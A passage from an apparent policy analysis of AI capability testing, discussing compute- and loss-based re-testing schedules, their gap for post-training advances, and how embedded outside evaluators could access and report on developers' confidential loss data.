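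The interval between tests limits how much notice an early sign can give. A sign may become visible when the dangerous model is still a factor of $s$ in compute away, while the developer tests at every $r$-fold increase in compute. If the sign appears just after a test, only a factor of $s/r$ remains when the developer sees it. Snell and colleagues' best fine-tuning forecast, on MMLU, had $s = 4.3$. With tests at every fourfold increase, the remaining margin could be as little as 8% more compute. With tests at every doubling, it would be at least a factor of 2.15. On CommonsenseQA, where $s$ was 1.9, the ability could arrive before any test had shown the sign under either schedule.

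Loss could help set the testing schedule, because it reflects both more compute and better methods. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, since greater efficiency seems to account for much of the recent acceleration in AI research. If a developer re-tested whenever its loss fell by 0.02, tests would become more frequent as progress sped up, from about one round a year at OpenAI's old rate to one every seven weeks at the new rate.

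Using loss to decide when to re-test is much less demanding than using it to set a limit. Nobody has to know what happens at a loss of 0.69, and an unnecessary trigger leads only to an extra round of tests. But this schedule would have missed o1, which gained its abilities with no change in pretraining loss. It therefore needs a second trigger for post-training, such as a fixed number of months or any large new reinforcement-learning run. Re-testing also finds only what the tests cover, which is the main weakness of watching graded scores too.

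### Access to the measurements

Every rule based on loss depends on data that companies control. The Rupture Brief notes that neither Pachocki's essay nor Altman and Brockman's includes outside checks, while Kaplan's reply proposes evaluators embedded in the laboratories. Anthropic says it plans to give such evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk-assessment teams, so they can verify its safety practices and monitor key metrics.

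Evaluators who see a developer's confidential evidence may not be able to publish it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators saw confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let them publish their main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Nathan Calvin, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, suspected that the redacted material included Anthropic's perplexity scores. Anthropic published its loss curve a month after the report.

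An embedded evaluator could run all three alarm rules and tell the public when an alarm went off, without publishing the underlying numbers. Other researchers would have to rely on the evaluator's interpretation. This is a real limitation because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.
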